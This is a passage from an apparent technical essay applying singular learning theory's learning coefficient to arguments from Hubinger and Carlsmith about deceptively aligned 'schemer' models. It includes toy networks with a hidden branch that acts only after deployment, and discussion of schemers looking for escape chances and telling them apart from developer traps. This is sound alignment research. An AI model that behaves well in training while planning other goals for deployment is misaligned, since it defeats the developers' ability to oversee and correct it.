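*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* contains the nearest existing measurement. Scherlis and Belrose start from a trained network and move away from it in random directions until the average KL divergence from its answers passes a threshold. They then convert the distances into a volume. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimate that a random initialization would land within 0.01 nats of the trained network with probability 1 in 10^(360 million), or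 about 1.2 billion bits. Without adjustment, this method nearly always gives volumes that are far too small, so they sample flatter directions more often, which raises the estimate. The true number of bits may be lower still.

This is an average over a dataset, so, like λ, it misses the network's behavior on inputs outside the data. In a test on images of handwritten digits, several pixels were never used in the validation set, so the input weights for those pixels could change without limit and leave the measured behavior the same. Scherlis and Belrose keep the volume finite by measuring it under a Gaussian, but the estimate still doesn't account for what the network would do if those pixels lit up.

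An earlier forum exchange, *The RLCT =λ first-order term for in-distribution generalization error* (RLCT is another name for the learning coefficient), includes the objection that the theory treats all parameters left in the posterior as one hypothesis, although some may generalize very differently outside the training data. It suggests an easier way to find out which networks agree on all inputs, by comparing their hidden representations on the training data as well as their outputs. The earlier dormant unit, c·max(0, x − 2), shows that this cannot work in general. Networks with c = 0 and c = 10 have identical hidden representations on training inputs between 0 and 1, but their outputs differ at x = 3.

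### Programs and networks

Bushnaq also asked whether learning with a network resembles learning with programs. He guesses that a learner over programs can do about as well as any network learner, with a fixed penalty for describing the architecture. He thinks the reverse, that a network learner does about as well as a program learner with a fixed penalty, is likely false for arbitrary architectures. If the reverse held for some architecture, then a behavior with a short program would also take little information to specify over all inputs in that network.

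When a reader suggested recurrent networks, Bushnaq replied that he hadn't tried them, but that he had tried to prove the reverse claim for transformers that reason step by step and had not quite succeeded. The obstacle is spare neurons. If a network stores a program with one ReLU neuron per bit, a short program leaves some neurons unused, and a very negative bias keeps them from firing. Their other weights can then take almost any value, but the proof requires that they can take any value. The dormant unit with t > 1 had the same problem on a small scale, since keeping it dormant took 0.4 bits.

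In *Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, Musat (2026) proves a result about looped networks, which apply the same weights repeatedly, with weights stored at fixed precision. The smallest weight norm with which such a network can output a given string equals the length of the shortest program for that string, up to a logarithmic factor. At fixed precision the norm is essentially the number of nonzero weights, so a spare neuron with all its weights at zero adds nothing to it. This avoids Bushnaq's obstacle by changing the prior. The theorem applies to weight decay, not a uniform prior, and it is about producing one string, so it does not establish what a network does across all inputs.

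Even if a description length ranks solutions well, training may not find the best one. Shaw and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, built a training objective for transformers from a description length. On an algorithmic task, the objective favored a simple solution that generalized well, but standard optimizers starting from random weights failed to reach it. *Deep learning as program synthesis* argues that deep learning succeeds because it does carry out a practical search for simple programs, but presents this as a hypothesis that still needs formalizing.

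### What the bound does not settle

Bushnaq's bound limits a learner's total error when some network with a short description predicts well on all the inputs that arrive. It does not determine what the learner will answer the first time it receives a new kind of input.

In the simplified coin network, after many examples with the coin at the right-hand end, networks close to the intended behavior held about 3.5 percent of the posterior, and networks close to the proxy held about 11.7 percent. The proof also works if it starts from this posterior instead of the prior. (With numerical outputs, a version that uses average loss in place of log-probabilities gives the same result.) So if training continues with the coin elsewhere and the intended behavior as the correct answer, the learner's extra error from then on is at most log₂(1/0.035), about 4.8 bits, plus a tolerance of 0.007 bits per example.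 If the proxy's behavior were correct instead, the 4.8 bits would be 3.1. Both bounds allow for a learner that at first heads right wherever the coin is.

The bound also assumes that the learner sees the correct label after each prediction and updates on it. In the network u·x₁ + v·x₂, suppose v₀ = 1 and every training example has x₂ = 0. When inputs with x₂ = ±1 arrive, a learner that keeps updating loses ½ log(1 + S) nats on average over the first S of them, beyond the unavoidable loss from noise. This is the same expression as for rare inputs, and it doesn't depend on how many other examples the learner saw first. Over 10,000 such inputs, the total is 4.6 nats. A learner whose posterior stays fixed after training loses 0.35 nats on each of them, or about 3,500 in total. Developers usually fix a network's weights before deployment, and in that case C does not limit the total error on new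 inputs.

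## Do arguments that training favors simple misaligned goals carry over to the coefficient?

These arguments carry over only in part. A network that stores its own copy of a complicated objective has a higher learning coefficient λ than one that looks the objective up in its knowledge of the world, which largely agrees with the arguments. But λ need not be lower for a deceptive network than for an honest one that does the same lookup, and it does not depend on how simple a hidden goal is.

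### What the simplicity arguments count

Evan Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, argues that gradient descent will by default tend to produce deceptively aligned models. Such a model behaves well in training because it plans to pursue something else once training can no longer correct it. Hubinger assumes that training is thorough enough for every candidate to understand what the designers want and to act on it throughout training. Training performance then cannot separate the candidates, so this is the exact tie of the earlier sections. He compares three kinds of model:

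- An internally aligned model has the intended objective itself built in.
- A corrigibly aligned model has a pointer, an instruction to find out what the designers want and do that.
- A deceptively aligned model has some unrelated long-term goal and works out that playing along in training serves it.

Hubinger measures a model's simplicity by the length of the code needed to write down its algorithm in the weights. He divides each model into a world model, an optimization procedure and an objective, and assumes that the first two are the same for internally aligned, corrigible and deceptive models. The internally aligned model then has to specify the whole training objective, and the corrigible one an adequate pointer to it. The deceptive one needs only the simplest possible long-term goal, such as collecting paperclips. As the training objective becomes more complicated, the internally aligned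 and corrigible models need longer code, but the deceptive one does not.

The deceptive model also has to reason from its goal to its behavior. Hubinger replies that this takes more computation but doesn't lengthen the model's description, because the conclusions appear in the activations (the temporary values a network computes for each input) and not in the weights.

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith calls these deceptive models schemers and distinguishes two meanings of simplicity. "Re-writing simplicity" is the length of a program that does what the network does. "Parameter simplicity" is the number of parameters the network uses to encode its algorithm. He mostly uses the second, because parameters are a resource that training has to allocate.

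Carlsmith expects schemers to have simpler goals but thinks the difference is tiny. Every candidate model needs concepts such as honesty and reward in its world model, so the goals differ only in how many parameters it takes to point to the right concept. If the world model holds 2⁵⁰ concepts, a 50-bit address can pick out any of them. At one parameter per bit, a simpler goal saves at most about 50 parameters, in a network that may have a trillion. He adds that the schemer's extra reasoning might need parameters of its own.

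Fifty bits add much less to the free energy than fifty precisely determined parameters. Suppose a network stores a bit as the sign of a weight and ignores the weight's size. Fixing the sign halves the prior volume, which adds one bit to the free energy regardless of the amount of data. A weight that the data determine precisely adds ½ log₂ n bits for n examples, or about 10 bits for a million. Fifty signs therefore add 50 bits and leave λ unchanged, while fifty precise weights add about 500 bits and raise λ by 25.

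### The three models in a small network

A small network, again an illustration worked out from the definitions, shows which of these costs each model would pay. Let the input x consist of k independent features, each with mean zero and average square 2. What the designers want is the weighted sum θ₀·x. Training grades both the network's forecast of what they want and its action, and the correct value of each is θ₀·x. The network computes

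forecast = θ·x,

action = c·(g·x) + p·(θ·x) + h·z.

The k weights in θ are the world model. The k weights in g have room for a separate copy of the objective, and c sets how strongly the network uses that copy. The weight p is the pointer, which feeds the forecast into the action. The signal z is zero on every training input and 1 when the network has a real chance to act unsupervised, and h sets what it does then. The loss gap is

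K = |θ − θ₀|² + |c·g + p·θ − θ₀|².

| Solution | Settings | Numbers the data constrain | λ | λ for k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own copy | c = 1, g = θ₀, p = 0 | 2k: all of θ and all of g | k | 20 |
| Pointer | c = 0, p = 1, g unrelated to θ₀ | k + 2: all of θ, plus c and p | k/2 + 1 | 11 |

At a million examples and k = 20, the gap of 9 favors the region around the pointer by a factor of 10⁵⁴, ignoring constants. The gap is k/2 − 1, so it grows with the complexity of the objective. To this extent λ supports Hubinger's argument, because when an internally aligned model stores the objective twice, both copies add to λ.

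Changing the weight h doesn't affect the training loss in either row, so a branch that acts only after deployment doesn't increase λ. After deployment, a pointer network does what the designers want if h = 0 but not if h = 5.

A deceptive model in Hubinger's sense is supposed to behave well in training because of its hidden goal, so it is more than a corrigible model with an extra branch. We can represent this dependence by replacing p with a product q₁·q₂, where q₁ is how much weight the network gives to the long run and q₂ is how firmly it concludes that behaving well in training will serve its goal. Only the product affects the training outputs. The network has one more parameter and one more free direction, so λ is still k/2 + 1, even though the network uses this reasoning on every training input.

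Reasoning raises λ when the data constrain its steps separately. Suppose training contains ten kinds of situation, and the network works out how far to play along in each kind using a separate weight. The data then fix ten numbers, compared with one for the plain pointer. The nine extra numbers raise λ by 4.5, a penalty of about 90 bits at a million examples.

A network can make a yes-or-no decision without raising the learning coefficient λ if it decides by a wide margin, because small changes to the weights then don't change the decision. Checking whether it is still in training could work this way, since the check runs on every training input but always gives the same answer. The training data constrain the strength of that answer if it affects the network's action. If only the yes or no affects the action, the check reduces the prior volume somewhat but adds nothing to λ.

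Hubinger's remark about activations holds for λ only if the reasoning uses weights that the rest of training already constrains, or weights with slack. A general-purpose planner that the network needs anyway would meet this condition.

λ does not depend on the number of reasoning steps, so it leaves out the extra computation that Hubinger and Carlsmith both regard as the main disadvantage of deception. Hubinger calls this disadvantage a real but weak source of hope, because he expects developers to move away from training methods that favor fast algorithms, which he argues generalize worse. Carlsmith guesses that it outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal. A schemer has to keep checking for chances to escape and tell real ones from traps that its developers set. That effort affects the free energy only if it makes the training outputs worse, and then only through the loss.

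### What a hidden goal costs

A deceptive model's goal adds to its description length, and the argument relies on that addition being small. The goal's content adds nothing to λ as long as it has no effect on the training outputs. Hubinger himself points out that a deceptive model performs equally well in training whether it cares about gold coins, stamps or paperclips. The weights that distinguish these goals can then vary without changing the training outputs, so a complicated goal adds no more to λ than a simple one.

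The two measures therefore have different implications for what a schemer would want. Carlsmith notes that a strong preference for simple goals, if nothing else mattered, should produce schemers with the simplest possible goal. If that goal were maximizing hydrogen, training on gold coins would produce a hydrogen maximizer. He is skeptical of this prediction, and it does not follow from λ. When several goals lead to the same training behavior through the same machinery, which one the model learns depends on the prior or on the path training took.

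Carlsmith also examines the counting argument, which holds that training probably produces a goal that motivates scheming because many goals would do so and few would motivate honest good behavior. In the free energy, the number of goals affects a region's volume, which belongs to the constant term. His example has 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for each non-schemer goal, which is a factor of 100 bits, or 69 nats. With a million examples, a difference of 5 in λ or of 0.00007 in loss per example would cancel it. Carlsmith makes a similar point about gradient descent, noting that if each step can rule out half the remaining goals, 100 steps are enough to offset that ratio.

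Hubinger asks how many bits of pressure designers would need to add to get an aligned model, and contrasts 10 bits with 10,000. With a million training examples, 10 bits corresponds to a gap of about 0.5 in the learning coefficient λ, and 10,000 bits to a gap of about 500.

The prior can still make such a goal very unlikely, just as it made specific unseen behaviors unlikely earlier. The toy network's hidden behavior depends on one weight, but a coherent plan after deployment would depend on many. If the plan needed 1,000 weights that nothing else used, each confined to a tenth of its range, the prior's penalty at a million training examples would equal the penalty from a gap of 167 in λ.

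A schemer made of machinery that stays dormant during training is therefore implausible under any broad prior. A more plausible schemer has a planner that is used constantly during training and chooses a different plan when the situation changes. Its later behavior comes from the same computation it used in training, so that behavior adds nothing to λ. Anyone arguing for deception still has to show that training produces such a planner with a long-term goal, which does not follow from λ.

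### When the simpler solution fits slightly worse

Carlsmith distinguishes two ways simplicity could matter. A simpler goal might free parameters that the network then uses to earn more reward, or training might favor simplicity in addition to reward. In the free energy, better use of parameters lowers n·L, while a preference among equally good solutions comes from λ log n and the constants. With a million examples, a gap of 1 in λ changes the free energy as much as a loss difference of about 0.000014 per example.

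The earlier scenario from Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, with a simple misaligned solution and a complex aligned one, depends on this trade-off because the two solutions have different losses. They imagine a constitution and thousands of pages of specifications that together make aligned behavior the unique best solution. A shortcut that complies on most training inputs could have fewer effective parameters and only a slightly higher loss.

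The critical sample size can be large. If the aligned solution has a coefficient 500 higher and a per-example loss 0.000001 lower, the posterior favors the shortcut until the sample size reaches about 12 billion.

The shortcut makes mistakes on the training distribution, so enough data of the same kind eventually rules it out, and a large enough test on fresh inputs could expose it. Hubinger's deceptive model makes no such mistakes. If its λ is lower than the aligned model's, more data of the same kind increases its advantage, and if the two λs are equal, more data doesn't change the odds. Only inputs on which the two models behave differently would help rule out the deceptive model.

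Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues' argument depends heavily on two assumptions, one of which is that the misaligned solution has the lower coefficient. They expect this partly because human values involve many edge cases and moral distinctions, but they don't measure it for any alignment specification. The earlier network that clipped losses had a lower λ than one implementation of the unclipped function and the same λ as another, so whether one function has a lower coefficient than another can depend on how they are implemented.

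The other assumption is that the lower-order terms of the two free energies cancel. Those terms contain the prior volumes that the counting argument relies on. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* says that with finite data, the theory's approximation for high-dimensional networks can be off by an amount exponential in something like the number of parameters.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also mention pruning and quantization, which shrink a trained network by deleting weights or storing them less precisely. Both tend to give up some performance for lower complexity, so they could move a network toward a shortcut even after it had learned the intended solution during training.

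### Does the theory say which functions networks favor?

All of this uses λ as a measure of what learning prefers. Joar Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, argues that the theory does not explain which functions neural networks favor, and so does not explain why they generalize well. Its theorems hold for any model that meets their conditions, including models that would generalize badly. He gives an example with 15 weights:

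f(x) = θ₁ + θ₂θ₃x + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅x⁴,

trained on the single point x = 1, y = 1. The theory applies to this model, but Skalse sees no reason for the model's preferences to match ours about which polynomials are plausible.

Murfet replied that λ measures how hard a function is to represent with a given model's parameters, not how complex the function is in itself. He agreed that one can build models in which the intuitively simpler function has the higher λ. He was not sure whether Skalse's polynomials were such a case.

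With one training point, K = ½(s − 1)², where s is the sum of the five coefficients. Raising θ₁ changes s at every solution, so the data constrain exactly one direction and λ = 1/2 everywhere. The constant 1, x² and x⁴ all fit, so they have the same λ. The prior does distinguish them. If each weight has a standard Gaussian prior, the typical size (the geometric mean) of θ₁ is about 0.53, while that of the five-weight product in front of x⁴ is about 0.04. High powers therefore tend to get small coefficients under the prior, but this does not affect λ.

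If the training inputs cover an interval instead, the data determine all five polynomial coefficients. Each adds 1/2 to λ, whether or not it is zero, so λ = 5/2 for every polynomial the model can learn, and only the multiplicity differs between them.

Both sides had made concessions by the end of the exchange. Murfet separated two puzzles: how a model with far more parameters than it needs can generalize at all, and why neural networks in particular do so on natural data. He thinks the theory comes close to resolving the first and is far from resolving the second. He also granted that introductory posts about the theory had misled some readers on this point. But he maintained that the theory narrows the second puzzle. In one version of the formula, the average error on new data is L₀ + (λ + ν)/n, where L₀ is roughly the loss of the best solution and ν is the singular fluctuation, another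 quantity from Watanabe's theory. The remaining question is why L₀, λ and ν are all low for neural networks on natural data.

Skalse accepted this as a real reduction of the problem. He also said that low λ almost certainly correlates with simplicity in neural networks, though the theorems don't establish it. Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, objected that λ does depend on how parameters map to functions, because K depends on that map. In his view, the theory addresses a different question about generalization from the one most deep-learning researchers ask.

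Even a complete answer to Skalse would leave the arguments about hidden goals mostly unaffected, because the error formula in the exchange covers new draws from the training distribution, where the deceptive and aligned models behave the same way. Skalse's correlation could make λ a reasonable proxy for the code length of whatever the network computes in training, but not for that of anything stored in weights that training does not constrain.

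### Posteriors and gradient descent

Developers train networks by gradient descent, so the posterior odds matter only if gradient descent tends to find roughly the solutions that the posterior favors. Hubinger makes his simplicity argument for a world of "low path dependence", in which training runs converge on roughly the same solution whatever happens early in training. He leans slightly toward thinking we are in that world.

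His main evidence is work by Mingard and colleagues, who compared how often gradient descent finds a particular solution with how often that solution appears among random initial weights that perform well. Hubinger describes the two probabilities as fairly similar. Carlsmith adds that, in Mingard's experiments with small networks, random weights were more likely to produce functions that compress well. These results support a link between gradient descent and prior volume, but they do not test whether the λ log n term governs the choice between solutions.

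Murfet told Filan that language models with about three million parameters go through four or five stages of training in which different things happen, and that most of these stages aren't visible in the loss curve. The theory predicts something similar for a posterior as the number of examples grows. But he stressed that no one has yet rigorously justified applying this prediction to training steps instead of examples.

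Other results suggest that the path training takes matters. Hubinger cites repeated fine-tuning runs of the language model BERT on the same data, which sometimes generalized very differently on related tasks. Reinforcement learning runs with identical setups sometimes learn the task and sometimes almost nothing. When only the random seed and the order of the data changed, some of Wang and Murfet's bracket networks learned a counting rule and others a nesting rule. A posterior could produce such a mixture if the two rules had nearly equal free energies, but so could a training process whose outcome depends on its early steps.

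One commenter in the Skalse thread thinks the difference between gradient descent and posterior sampling is badly underrated, citing networks that memorize modular addition even though a generalizing solution exists. Skalse replied that the memorizing solution also has some posterior weight, so gradient descent should find it occasionally. The test is whether gradient descent finds it more often than the posterior predicts, and neither of them had that comparison. Murfet thinks he sees a larger gap between Bayesian learning and gradient descent than Skalse does.

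Plain gradient descent also leaves free weights such as h at their initial values, while a posterior spreads them over their prior range. Neither process builds a working plan out of weights that are never used in training.

Hubinger has a second argument, for a world of "high path dependence", that doesn't rely on simplicity. Early in training, a network picks up rough proxies for what the designers want. Later it learns how its training works, and it then knows more about what they want than its proxies capture. Gradient descent could close this gap by improving a pointer to what the designers want, which takes many small steps with diminishing returns. Or it could turn an existing proxy into a long-term goal, which would improve performance at once by giving the network a reason to use everything it knows about the training objective.

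Carlsmith finds arguments about the path training takes fairly worrying, but he notes that gradient descent works by small changes and may never reach a change that helps only when complete. He also thinks a network shaped by reward may already be close to an acceptable goal. Free energy can be used to compare solutions, but it doesn't depend on the path between them. If the path determines the outcome, a network could become deceptive even where an aligned solution has the same loss and a lower λ.
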